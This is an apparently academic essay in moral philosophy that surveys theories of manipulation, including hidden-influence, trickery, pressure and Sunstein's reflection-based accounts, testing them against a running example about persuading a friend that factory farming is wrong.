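# Manipulation as Indifference to Reasons, in Moral Persuasion and in AI

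## What a theory of manipulation has to explain

Manipulation, in the sense that interests moral philosophers, is a way of influencing what other people believe, want, feel or do. Most writers contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The usual examples are guilt trips, nagging, flattery and carefully chosen half-truths. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) dates the first philosophical papers on the meaning of the word to the 1970s and finds few others before the 2000s. Then the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed "nudging" people towards better choices by changing how the options appear to them, and critics asked whether nudging is a kind of manipulation. Worries about online platforms, and more recently about AI, have since drawn more people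 to the subject.

Moral persuasion is a hard case for any theory of manipulation because it often works on people's feelings and often seems decent. Suppose Ada wants her friend Ben to believe that factory farming is wrong. She could argue that the animals suffer badly, that their suffering achieves little except cheaper meat, and that it is wrong to cause so much suffering for so little. She could wait until he orders a pork chop and make a remark that she knows will leave him feeling guilty. She could show him a shocking but accurate film from inside a pig farm. Or she could tell him, falsely, that all his friends already agree with her. Most people would call the argument fair and the false claim manipulative. They would be less sure about the remark and the film, and theories of manipulation disagree about both.

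### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. An influence can be manipulative without being wrong, though this is easy to miss because people mostly use the word "manipulation" to complain. For example, if an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, it seems natural to say both that he manipulated her and that he was right to do it.

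Few philosophers therefore hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Some think that it always counts against an act to some degree but can be outweighed. On this view, the interrogator would have done better to get the answer honestly if he could. Others presume that manipulation is wrong but think that certain settings cancel the presumption altogether, so that a footballer does nothing wrong by tricking a defender into going the wrong way. Still, how we define manipulation limits what we can say about when it is wrong, and vice versa. For example, anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that it is always wrong, must conclude that it is wrong to dress up for a job interview.

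Philosophers mostly test an answer to the identification question by proposing a set of conditions and then looking for cases that the conditions get wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that this method relies heavily on intuitions that may be limited to a rather narrow group, philosophers in rich Western countries. That is a fair worry about any single case, and a reason to prefer objections that include an explanation of why the theory fails.

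A moralized definition, such as "wrongful influence other than coercion", would settle both questions by making manipulation wrong by definition, just as defining murder as "wrongful homicide" makes murder wrong by definition. Allen Wood argues against moralized definitions of "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation". In his view, a moral argument ought to identify facts about a situation that give us good reason to condemn it, and a word that already contains the condemnation cannot pick out those facts. Jongepier and Klenk apply the point to social media. If someone asks what is wrong with these platforms, "they manipulate their users" sounds like an informative answer. On a moralized definition, it comes close to saying that the platforms influence their users wrongly, which the questioner had already assumed. Likewise, Ben could not cite manipulation as his reason for objecting to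 Ada's remark, since he would first have to show that the remark was wrong.

Wood also gives an example of manipulation that people might applaud, in which a politician silences a heckler through skilful handling instead of calling security. This example seems weaker than the argument about explanation, because a defender of the moralized definition can answer that the trick was still slightly regrettable and that calling security would have been worse.

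Wood's argument, though, applies only to definitions that include the verdict "wrong". It leaves room for definitions that use other evaluative words, such as "deceptive" or "bad reason", and leave open whether the influence was wrong. In the neighbouring debate about coercion, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses "moralized" more widely, for any account on which one needs prior normative judgments to tell whether coercion is happening. A theory of manipulation could easily escape Wood's argument and still be moralized in this wider sense. If manipulating Ben means giving him bad reasons, for example, someone has to judge which reasons are bad, even if nobody has yet judged that giving them is wrong.

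### Where an influence leads and how it works

Jongepier and Klenk sort theories of manipulation partly by where they look. On an outcome account, manipulation depends on where the influence leads: the target ends up harmed, say, or with a false belief. On a process account, it depends on how the influence works or why the influencer chose that method. (Jongepier and Klenk themselves have a further family, "norm views", on which somebody violates a norm. Where the norm in question governs how an influencer should go about influencing people, such views are process accounts in the present sense.)

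Ada's case shows why one might look for manipulation in the process of influence rather than in its result. Suppose that factory farming is wrong. Then each of her methods, if it succeeds, brings Ben to the same true belief. If a true conclusion were enough to make an influence non-manipulative, the lie about his friends would be no more manipulative than the argument. Now suppose that factory farming is permissible, and that Ada's argument contains an error neither of them has noticed. She has led Ben to a false conclusion, but she did so in good faith, and it would be odd to say that she manipulated him.

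An outcome theorist can reply to the first half of this that the lie does leave Ben with a false belief, though about his friends rather than about pigs. So it is better to look for cases where nothing is wrong with the beliefs or emotions the target ends up with. Cohen describes one. A person may have done something clearly wrong and ought to feel guilty, and someone else may still "rub it in" manipulatively. Societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, over what and in what language, and a rebuke can break these norms while producing a fitting emotion. Ada's remark over the pork chop might be manipulative in this way even if Ben ought to feel guilty.

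Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, offer another example. You love martinis, but you worry about your weight and agree that you should not spend the evening drinking. Your friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues say that your friends have manipulated you into a better decision. Some would instead call the friends tactful, and the verdict fits neatly with the theory that Susser and colleagues go on to defend. But the general point does not depend on that verdict. People still argue about whether nudges are manipulative even when they know that the nudges benefit those they affect. Jongepier and Klenk add that a bad end state can have many causes. Coercion and bad luck also frustrate people's interests, so the end state alone cannot distinguish manipulation from them.

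One might also want a theory to be content-neutral, giving the same verdict whatever attitude the influencer promotes and whether or not that attitude is correct. Suppose a pork producer wants Ben to think factory farming acceptable and tells him, as falsely as Ada did, that all his friends think so. On a content-neutral account, the producer's lie is manipulative only if Ada's is too. This is attractive because Ada and the producer could then agree about who had manipulated Ben while still disagreeing about factory farming. Process accounts look well placed to be content-neutral, but they aren't automatically neutral. If the relevant feature of the process is whether it gives Ben *good* reasons, then deciding whether he was manipulated may require deciding who is right about factory farming.

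### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They argue that persuasion and coercion both work through the target's conscious decision-making, while manipulation bypasses it. Even someone with a gun to his head understands his situation and decides to comply. Once Ben notices that someone is trying to influence him, he can take the attempt into account and resist it. If he never notices, he acts on someone else's plan while believing that he is acting on his own, which is supposed to explain why people who find out later say that they feel like puppets. An influence can be open even if the target does not understand the psychology involved. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there, so its influence is not hidden.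 It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put the picture there, hoping that smokers would take up drinking. By this standard Ada's lie is manipulative, while the film and the guilt-inducing remark are not, provided that Ben can see what she is trying to do.

The best-known objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a guilt trip described by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, which Klenk (2021) quotes in full in *(Online) manipulation*. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend together he keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels. Mike hides nothing, and the guilt trip works even though Janice may know exactly what he is doing and why. Since this looks like a plain case of manipulation,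 manipulation does not have to be hidden.

Susser and colleagues deny that this case is manipulation. They say that Mike coerced Janice if she could not resist the guilt, and that otherwise she was moved by bad reasons but the decision was still her own. This is consistent, but it seems to stretch the categories of coercion and persuasion a good deal. The philosopher Moti Gorin gives an example that is even harder to fit into them. A man openly drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, so that she will relapse and lose a promotion to him. If she gives in, it sounds wrong to say that he coerced her, and worse to say that he persuaded her with bad reasons.

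Klenk also has an argument that doesn't rely on anyone's reaction to these cases. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, then no manipulation takes place when the target sees through the influence. Whether a car salesman manipulates a customer by playing on her pride would then depend on whether she notices. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would deal with the salesman, but not with Mike, who isn't trying to hide anything.

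Trickery accounts start from the idea that a manipulator leads people astray. According to Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, our mental states have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what we believe we have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Lying is then one form of manipulation, alongside tempting, distracting and stirring up unwarranted anger. The account also explains well why appeals to feeling are often innocent. In Noggle's example, which is close to Ada's film, someone describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering its proper weight. Noggle thinks this is no more manipulative than rational argument, because it tries to improve the listener's state of mind.

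For Noggle, the influencer's own view of the ideals determines what counts as proper weight, just as whether I lie depends on what I believe and not on what is true. An influencer can then always tell whether she is manipulating someone, but sincerity becomes a complete defence. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone, however vile his conduct is in other respects. By the same reasoning, Mike doesn't manipulate Janice, since in Barnhill's story he thinks it appropriate for her to feel extremely guilty. Ada's remark, too, is manipulative only if she is trying to make Ben feel guiltier than she thinks he should. Other trickery theorists prefer an objective standard, on which the mental state really has to be faulty. This removes the sincere influencer's defence, but we must then decide whether guilt about eating pork is appropriate before we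 can say whether Ada's remark was manipulative, so the account is no longer content-neutral.

Peer pressure raises a different problem for trickery theories. In a variant of the example, Ben's friends really do agree with Ada, and she tells him truthfully that they will think less of him if he keeps eating factory-farmed meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists peer pressure with nagging, charm offensives and emotional blackmail as tactics that seem manipulative even though it is hard to find any trick in them or any faulty state of mind that they produce. How serious the problem is depends on Ada's aim. If she wants to change Ben's moral belief, a trickery theorist can say that she is directing his attention to something irrelevant, since his friends' disapproval has no bearing on whether factory farming is wrong. If she only wants him to stop ordering pork, the theorist can't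 give this answer. Ordering it really would lose him his friends' good opinion, and he may be quite right to take that into account.

Noggle has since argued that pressure also involves a mistake, because it works through weakness of will and the target gives in against his own better judgment. Cohen replies with another of Barnhill's cases. Your partner wants a family camping trip and you don't, so during the discussion your partner asks the children who wants to go camping. They cheer, and you correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. You have given in to manipulation without making a mistake.

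Perhaps manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this account in a 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a patient who remains unconvinced that he should take a drug but agrees to because his doctor will clearly be upset if he refuses. The doctor hasn't coerced him, since he could refuse, but she hasn't persuaded him either. On this account, influence runs along a scale from rational persuasion to coercion, with manipulation in between. Mike's guilt trip fits the account well, and so does the truthful warning about Ben's friends.

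But plenty of manipulation involves no pressure. A person who mentions one option first, because she knows that the order affects what people choose, puts no pressure on anyone. Cohen also doubts that the scale is in the right order even where there is pressure. A gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer much harder to resist, yet people call the threat coercion, while the offer is at most manipulation. Most writers who discuss pressure, though, claim only that *some* manipulation consists of it.

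Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases than either account alone, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. Cohen concludes that no definition will succeed, and that "manipulation" names a cluster of features that cases share to different degrees. Cohen may be right, but it would be premature to accept this before trying theories based less on what happens to the target and more on the influencer's choice of method. Sunstein asks whether an influence appeals sufficiently to the target's capacity for reflection, and Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, describes manipulators as indifferent to whether their method reveals reasons.

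"Reasons" here means normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of doing, believing or feeling something. The suffering of pigs, for example, may count in favour of disapproving of factory farming. Philosophers disagree about what makes a claim about moral reasons correct. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Expressivism is the view that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe moral facts.

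## Sunstein on too little appeal to reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", and the version he published in 2016 keeps this wording. On this account, whether Ada manipulated Ben depends on how far her method engaged or appealed to his ability to think the matter over, not on what he ended up believing.

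Sunstein first considers the same definition without "sufficiently" and rejects it because it would cover too much. It could cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, a transport department that runs a graphic campaign against texting while driving, or a politician who defends same-sex marriage by movingly describing the lives of same-sex couples. Sunstein thinks we could argue for a long time about whether any of them appeal to reflection, and that even if they don't, we wouldn't have to call them manipulative. The politician's speech is moral persuasion much like Ada's film. The word "sufficiently" is there to exclude ordinary emotional appeals, so the definition depends heavily on it.

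### Engaging a capacity and appealing to it

The capacity for reflection is the ability to weigh considerations before choosing. Sunstein explains it with a distinction from psychology between "System 1", which is fast and automatic, and "System 2", which is slow and calculating. System 1 leads someone to eat a brownie, while System 2 lets them consider whether eating it is a good idea, all things considered. Manipulators often target System 1 and try to bypass System 2, most obviously in subliminal advertising. Sunstein treats the two systems as a convenient simplification, and he doesn't want his definition to depend on disputed psychology or on whether emotions are themselves judgments of value. An appeal to feeling is therefore not automatically manipulative.

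The definition covers efforts to influence *choices*, so taking a friend to lunch only to cheer her up isn't manipulation, even though lunch doesn't appeal to her powers of deliberation. But Ada may only want Ben to think differently about factory farming, and people don't normally choose their moral beliefs. The obvious way to extend the definition is to include the capacity to reflect on what to believe, approve of or feel guilty about. Sunstein's reasoning seems compatible with this, although people usually feel guilty without deliberating, unlike when they buy a car.

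Sunstein draws no explicit line between "engage" and "appeal to", but an influence can do one without the other. It appeals to someone's capacity for reflection if it offers them something to reflect on, and it engages that capacity if it gets them to reflect. If Ada explains her argument about the pigs when Ben is exhausted, and he agrees without understanding any of it, she has appealed to his reflection without engaging it. If a subliminal advertisement misfires, and a viewer puzzled by his sudden craving for popcorn stops to ask himself whether he is hungry, the advertiser has engaged his reflection without appealing to it. Strictly read, the definition counts neither case as manipulation, since an influence has to fail on both counts to be manipulative. That seems right for Ada but wrong for the advertiser.

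Sunstein's own remarks seem to favour "engage". He describes the standard as objective, in that it depends on whether the influencer has in fact sufficiently engaged the target's capacities. He also allows that one advertising campaign might manipulate some viewers and not others, depending on whether it makes them think. Like the hidden-influence view, this reading has the drawback that whether the car salesman manipulated his customer depends on how she happened to respond. If we emphasise "appeal to" instead, the account is more about the influencer's method. It is already partly about the influencer, since Sunstein requires manipulation to be intentional, which rules out things like snow that can change what people do without making them think.

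Sunstein's definition uses both "sufficiently" and "to the extent that". On the natural reading, the first sets a threshold and the second measures how far an influence falls below it. Subliminal advertising falls far below, and a waiter's tone of voice perhaps a little. Sunstein accepts that manipulation in this sense is widespread in politics, markets, friendship and family life, and that much of it is harmless. Gatignon and Le Nagard (2016), in *Manipulating Consumers is not Marketing*, want a narrower definition that people cannot confuse with the more neutral idea of social influence. Klenk thinks that an act either is or isn't manipulative, and that only its wrongness comes in degrees. A scale does at least suit cases like Ada's remark over the pork chop, where people hesitate to say simply that it is or isn't manipulative.

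### A surgeon, a cafeteria and a cigarette packet

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, but the first is more comforting. Sunstein considers it mildly manipulative for officials to warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour, when the risk would go from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He also discusses officials who tell people how much they will lose by failing to save energy, because losses move people more than equal gains. He sees a good argument that this is not manipulative, since people remain fully capable of assessing the overall effects. The surgeon's case looks closer to the energy case, because anyone who hears that 90% survive can work out that 10% don't, while "triple" leaves out the number people most need.

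But they may not work it out. Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, a commentary on Sunstein's essay, recalls a pair of questions devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. When people imagine being $300 richer and must choose between a further $100 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing, most take the $100. When they imagine being $500 richer and must choose between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, most gamble. Both questions offer the same choice, between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500, yet people answer them differently even with all the numbers in front of them. If engaging a patient's capacity for reflection means that she actually looks beyond the frame, a surgeon who chooses the frame to sway her may well be manipulating her, but he isn't if it is enough to give her the information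 she would need to do so. He could satisfy both readings by giving her both figures.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, considers a school cafeteria whose manager puts the healthy food at eye level because he knows that placement affects how much of it people take. Klenk judges this arguably manipulative. Sunstein's treatment of default rules suggests the opposite. A default is what people get if they do nothing, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan, and it works partly through inertia. Sunstein admits that an official who relies on this is in a sense exploiting System 1. But there has to be some default, and people do reject the ones they really dislike if opting out is easy. He concludes that choosing one default over another isn't manipulative so long as the official hides nothing. The same reasoning applies to the cafeteria, since some food has to go at eye level and students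 who want cake can still take it.

The manager has to arrange the food somehow, but that doesn't justify choosing *this* arrangement because of its effect on people who aren't thinking. Similarly, everyone who speaks has to use some tone of voice, but a person can still choose a tone in order to frighten someone. A better defence is that choosing lunch doesn't require much reflection, so little reflection is missing. This would be less convincing if the manager moved the meat to a back corner in the hope that students would gradually come to find meat-eating distasteful. Their physical options would be the same, but he would be changing a moral attitude without giving them anything to think about.

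Sunstein says most about graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to require them, and a trial judge objected that the images were calculated to provoke people into quitting rather than inform them. (A court of appeals later struck the rule down for lack of evidence.) The warnings hide nothing, but Sunstein thinks an influence can be both open and manipulative. He agrees that the pictures are meant to produce a visceral response, but he thinks whether they are manipulative depends partly on what people understand after seeing them, which is an empirical question. If many people understand the risks of smoking better than before, there is a good argument that nobody has manipulated them.

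This is a sensible test for Ada's film too. If Ben comes away with a clearer idea of how the pigs live, the film has given him something to reflect on, however upset he is. But the test depends on the target's final state, which a process account was supposed to do without. Sunstein could answer that better understanding is only evidence that reflection has taken place. It isn't very strong evidence, since people can pick up accurate beliefs from a picture without reflecting on anything.

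He also counts it as egregious manipulation to use a vivid description of winning the lottery to sell a ticket, or of dying in a plane crash to get someone to take the train. The likely reason these would be worse than a photograph of a diseased lung is that lottery wins and plane crashes are very rare, so the vivid description gives them far more weight than they deserve, while smoking kills a great many people. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about how much weight a consideration deserves, not about how much reflection took place.

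### How much reflection is enough

Sunstein complains that manipulators lead people to choose without sufficiently assessing the costs and benefits "on the chooser's own terms", and he wants an objective standard for how much reflection is sufficient. He writes of people who can "justly complain" that they had no fair chance to decide for themselves, and he compares "sufficiently" with Barnhill's talk of falling short of ideals, both of which are normative notions. But in speaking of "the chooser's own terms" he sometimes writes as if the target could set the standard, with no need for a normative judgment. Enough reflection would then be as much as Ben, in a calm moment, thinks such a choice deserves. Some people think that hardly anything deserves reflection, and on this reading it would be nearly impossible to manipulate them.

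The account is not free of norms, but in one respect it is neutral about conclusions. The question of factory farming deserves the same amount of thought whether Ada or the pork producer is doing the persuading, and whichever of them is right. If a method gives Ben too little to reflect on when Ada uses it, it also does so when the producer uses it. But the two may disagree about how much thought the question deserves. The producer may say that what Ben eats is a matter of taste, and that a nice photograph of a pork chop leaves out nothing he needed to consider. Ada will reply that it is a serious moral question, and that the photograph distracts him from it. To decide whether the photograph is manipulative, we have to take some view of how much is at stake, which is part of what they disagree about. So setting the standard may not be neutral, even though the account is neutral between the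 two sides once the standard is set.

The quality of reflection matters as well as the amount. The producer could manipulate Ben by sending him a thick dossier of selected studies and letting him read it for weeks. Baron (2016), in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, proposes that Sunstein distinguish good reflection from bad. On this proposal, good reflection is actively open-minded and serves the decision maker's goals, and manipulation is designed to prevent it or the choice it would lead to. Some amendment like this seems necessary. Without it, a lie that gives people plenty to think about would be hard to classify, and Sunstein himself objects to lies because liars don't engage people on the merits. But the amendment requires a further standard for what counts as reasoning well.

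Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, raises a different objection, that living well takes some reflection, but not "at every turn". There need be nothing wrong with liking a drink because it tastes good and comes in a pretty bottle. Klenk cites Barnhill in arguing that, similarly, much influence does not aim at deliberation at all and still isn't manipulative. Moral life is full of examples. If a child cries and a passer-by feels sorry for her and stops to help, it would be odd to wish that the child had engaged the passer-by's capacity for deliberation first.

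Sunstein has a good reply, which again relies on the word "sufficiently". When a response is properly automatic, it calls for no reflection, so an influence that prompts none can still appeal to reflection sufficiently. But this reply strengthens Barnhill's main objection. She argues that one can also manipulate people by feeding "bad inputs" to a response that is properly automatic. Suppose Ada's film is silent and she dubs on the squealing of other, more distressed animals. Ben's pity, like the passer-by's, doesn't require deliberation, yet the soundtrack looks manipulative. If the situation called for no reflection, too little reflection can't be what makes the soundtrack manipulative.

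One could answer that the film does call for some reflection, because Ben will go on to draw moral conclusions from what he feels. But that answer doesn't cover someone who only wants Ben to feel pity. In a footnote to the 2015 essay, Sunstein had already thanked Barnhill for raising the main point and conceded that unreflective efforts to change properly unreflective judgments might also be manipulative, so his definition may not cover everything. That gap may be minor for a theory of consumer choice, but it is larger for a theory of moral persuasion, because moral persuasion relies heavily on pity, guilt and disgust.

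Klenk objects more generally that Sunstein can identify manipulation only by relying on an unstated theory of appropriate influence. Klenk thinks such a theory should be used later, to determine which manipulation is wrong. His objection seems to describe Sunstein's account correctly. Sunstein never spells out the standard behind "sufficiently", but his verdicts on lottery advertisements and energy campaigns rely on it.

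It is less clear that the charge seriously weakens Sunstein's definition. Sunstein says that "sufficiently" concerns how much reflection is involved, not whether the influence is justified. His definition therefore doesn't contain the verdict "wrong", and Wood's argument against moralized definitions doesn't apply to it. It is moralized only in the wider sense that applying it requires some normative judgment. Klenk's own definition mentions reasons, which are normative too, so he can hardly object to normative vocabulary as such. He can fairly ask for an explicit standard, though, since Sunstein doesn't supply one.

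### What the 2025 book changes

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein now writes that no definition captures all of what manipulation is. The first chapter, *Defining Manipulation*, describes it as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This wording replaces "sufficiently engage or appeal to" with "respect". The change makes it easier to exclude innocent influence, since one can respect a capacity without appealing to it, as the maker of a pretty bottle presumably does. But "respect" is more obviously a moral word than "sufficiently", and Klenk could say that the hidden theory is now explicit.

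Sunstein would agree up to a point. He still thinks we can identify manipulation before we judge it, but he also says that his preferred definitions "embed something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong". He compares defining the word with interpretation as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it, where the interpreter tries both to fit a practice and to show it in its best light. If a definition has both aims, it is not surprising that it includes some evaluation.

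The book also has more about trickery, and describes manipulation as "often (not always)" a kind of trickery. In an interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters after the book came out, Sunstein dropped the qualification and called manipulation a form of trickery that fails to treat people as capable of reflective choice. As an example, he said that he had worked on the book for 15 years, that he had two children and two dogs, and that he didn't know how he would cope if people disliked it. This example is awkward for the unqualified definition, and the book's more cautious wording is better. A plea like this can work on someone who sees exactly what the speaker is doing, and it could work just as well if every word were true.

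Sunstein gives a second, different account of manipulation in a chapter on social pressure. It concerns things that people buy or use but wish did not exist. In the research he describes in the interview, students would want perhaps $50 or $100 to give up social media for a month, but would pay to give it up if everyone else in their group did too. They stay on the platforms to avoid being left out. A student could reflect carefully and still decide to stay, so the problem is not too little reflection. This account departs from the 2015 essay and supports Sunstein's doubt that one definition is enough.

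The best-known proposal in the book is a right not to be manipulated. Sunstein had already argued in *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) that both Kantians and welfarists should endorse a moral right of this kind. For the law, *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) recommends starting with bans on particular practices, because a general ban could be vague and too broad. His examples are hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He treats the worst cases as a kind of theft. In a Guardian article, *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), he suggests that companies should not bill people on terms they never actively agreed to, unless those people clearly would have agreed if asked. He likens the new right to the right to privacy in 1890, when two American lawyers proposed it without being able to say exactly what it covered. He also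 urges caution about applying the right not to be manipulated to politics.

This is consistent with Sunstein's 2015 essay, in which he was sceptical of regulating manipulation in general but favoured rules for credit cards and mortgages. A court enforcing the billing rule would ask whether the customer had agreed, or would have, without needing to measure how much she had reflected. Sunstein can therefore leave "sufficiently" out of the rule where he most needs precision. That seems wise as legislation, but it doesn't explain what the word means.

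### Respect, welfare and outcomes

Sunstein gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong, and *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), another chapter of the book, presents them together. The Kantian reason is that manipulators deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. Someone who studies the psychology of influence to get her friends to do what she wants uses them as instruments, whether or not they benefit. The strength of this objection depends on people's roles and on what they have consented to. Everyone knows that an advertiser wants to sell something, and an alcoholic may beg his wife to use any trick that will keep him sober.

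The welfarist objection to manipulation concerns how well people's lives go. Adults generally know more than outsiders do about their own situation, tastes and values, as John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek argued. A manipulator replaces their choice with his own, though he is likely to know less. He also didn't simply try to persuade them, which suggests that he may not have their interests at heart. Shafir rejects the premise, arguing that people are often poor judges of what will make them better off and that the evidence shows small details sway them all the time. In one study, a picture of a smiling woman on a lender's letter attracted as many male borrowers as a cut of 4.5 percentage points in the monthly interest rate. Shafir asks what a "manipulation-free" choice would even look like, and concludes that well-meaning people should be more willing to manipulate for good ends.

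Sunstein can accept some of this, since for a welfarist the case against manipulation is only a presumption. He imagines a manipulator who is kind, knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake, and says welfarists ought to celebrate such a person. For him, outcomes affect whether manipulation is wrong, but not whether something counts as manipulation. He rejects Barnhill's proposal that manipulation typically works against the target's interests, because a salesman might manipulate you into buying a car that you go on to love. *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (Sunstein 2016), a reply to his commentators, also separates identifying manipulation from judging it. Sunstein can therefore give a process account of what manipulation is and still consider outcomes when he judges it. Baron's amendment would blur this distinction by putting the decision maker's goals into the definition.

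The welfarist reason also does not fit moral persuasion well. Ben may know better than Ada what he likes to eat and what he can afford, but this gives him no special insight into whether factory farming is wrong. If Ada manipulates him into believing that it is wrong, it is hard to object that she has overridden his superior knowledge. A welfarist who counts the pigs' welfare as well as Ben's might even approve, if the manipulation spared enough pigs. The Kantian objection still applies, because Ada bypassed Ben's judgment on a question he was entitled to think through for himself.

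## Influence that does not track reasons

Some manipulators seem to need their targets to judge well, although the Kantian objection assumes that a manipulator bypasses the target's judgment. In a 1995 essay on politics, the philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...". He picks a consideration because it will move the target, whether or not it justifies anything. Mills therefore defined a manipulator as someone who offers reasons or arguments that he knows to be bad and disguises them as good.

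Mills says that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that a good reason can also work better than a bad one, and someone who cares only about what works will then use the good one. If a person is manipulative because he cares only about what works, the quality of the reasons he uses can't settle whether he is manipulative.

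Marcia Baron (not the Baron who wanted to amend Sunstein's definition) reached a related idea by studying character. Her *Manipulativeness* treats being manipulative as a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue in between. Manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, while people at the opposite extreme won't offer useful advice or try to stop a drunk friend from driving home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that going too far isn't unique to manipulation. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop is going too far, but he isn't manipulating her.

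A later paper by Baron, quoted in the encyclopedia, comes closer to a definition. The manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants, and shows "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". He need not be aware that he is doing this. A reckless driver doesn't want to hit anyone, and likewise someone who influences others recklessly needn't want them to reason badly. Baron can therefore count Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, which Noggle couldn't, if Mike would have tried to make Janice feel guilty whether or not she deserved it.

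### Gorin's case against the common view

Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities, contrary to the common view at the time. These are the capacities to revise one's beliefs logically, assess options by one's own beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values to new information, and act on one's judgment of what one has most reason to do. Gorin considers what "bypass" and "subvert" might mean and, for each reading, finds cases of manipulation that it leaves out.

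An influence could bypass these capacities by making no use of them. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder, and her own reasoning plays no part in the change. But a candidate who doubts that God exists and quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives needs them to reason. They have to infer that he is like them and see this as a reason to vote for him.

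Some manipulators subvert reasoning by putting people into a state that interferes with it, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill. A definition based on these cases would leave out manipulators who exploit a weakness that is already there. Gorin imagines a doctor who has decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment she insists on. He tells her that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, and she "refuses" it. He subverts her reasoning by using a known bias, without upsetting her or clouding her mind.

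If the job of reasoning is to serve a person's goals in light of what he already believes, Gorin has a counterexample. Jacques believes in God and has concluded, after long reflection, that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has done nothing to stop Jacques from reasoning carefully from his own beliefs.

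One could reply that reasoning is supposed to lead people to do what they actually have reason to do, whatever they believe. In that case James did subvert Jacques's reasoning, since Jacques presumably had no good reason to die. To refute this last version of the view, Gorin needs cases in which people are manipulated but still do what they have good reason to do, and do it for those reasons.

Gorin offers two cases of this kind. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and he gains your trust beforehand by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, Candidate Green runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she can't win if she makes this her main issue. She finds out from pollsters what voters care about most, adopts the popular positions whether or not she agrees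 with them, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then pushes ahead with climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may also have been the right ones. In that case, her voters followed good arguments to correct conclusions, and their reasoning worked as it should. If Green still manipulated them, the common view is false.

Klenk gives a simpler version in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. A politician notices that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, though she doesn't care about it at all. Klenk considers whether the voters broke a norm such as "do not act on disingenuous influences". But manipulating people would then mean getting them to break a norm against falling for manipulation, which is close to circular. He concludes that the politician must have broken a norm instead.

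### What it takes to track reasons

Gorin's own account appears in a 2018 chapter on paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He describes manipulation there as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that the target's rationality can survive intact. It is natural to understand "track" counterfactually. An influence tracks reasons if it varies with the reasons there are, so that the influencer would have argued differently, or for something else, if the reasons had been different. (People use "reasons" in several senses, and the encyclopedia objects that accounts like Gorin's are hard to assess until we know which one they mean.)

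Green would have used her arguments for the popular policies even if they had contained a serious flaw, provided that voters would never have noticed it. She would have dropped them if they had been just as good but had not moved voters. Her speeches therefore vary with the polls and not with the merits of the policies. A sincere colleague could give the same speech word for word, but he would withdraw it if he found a serious flaw in it.

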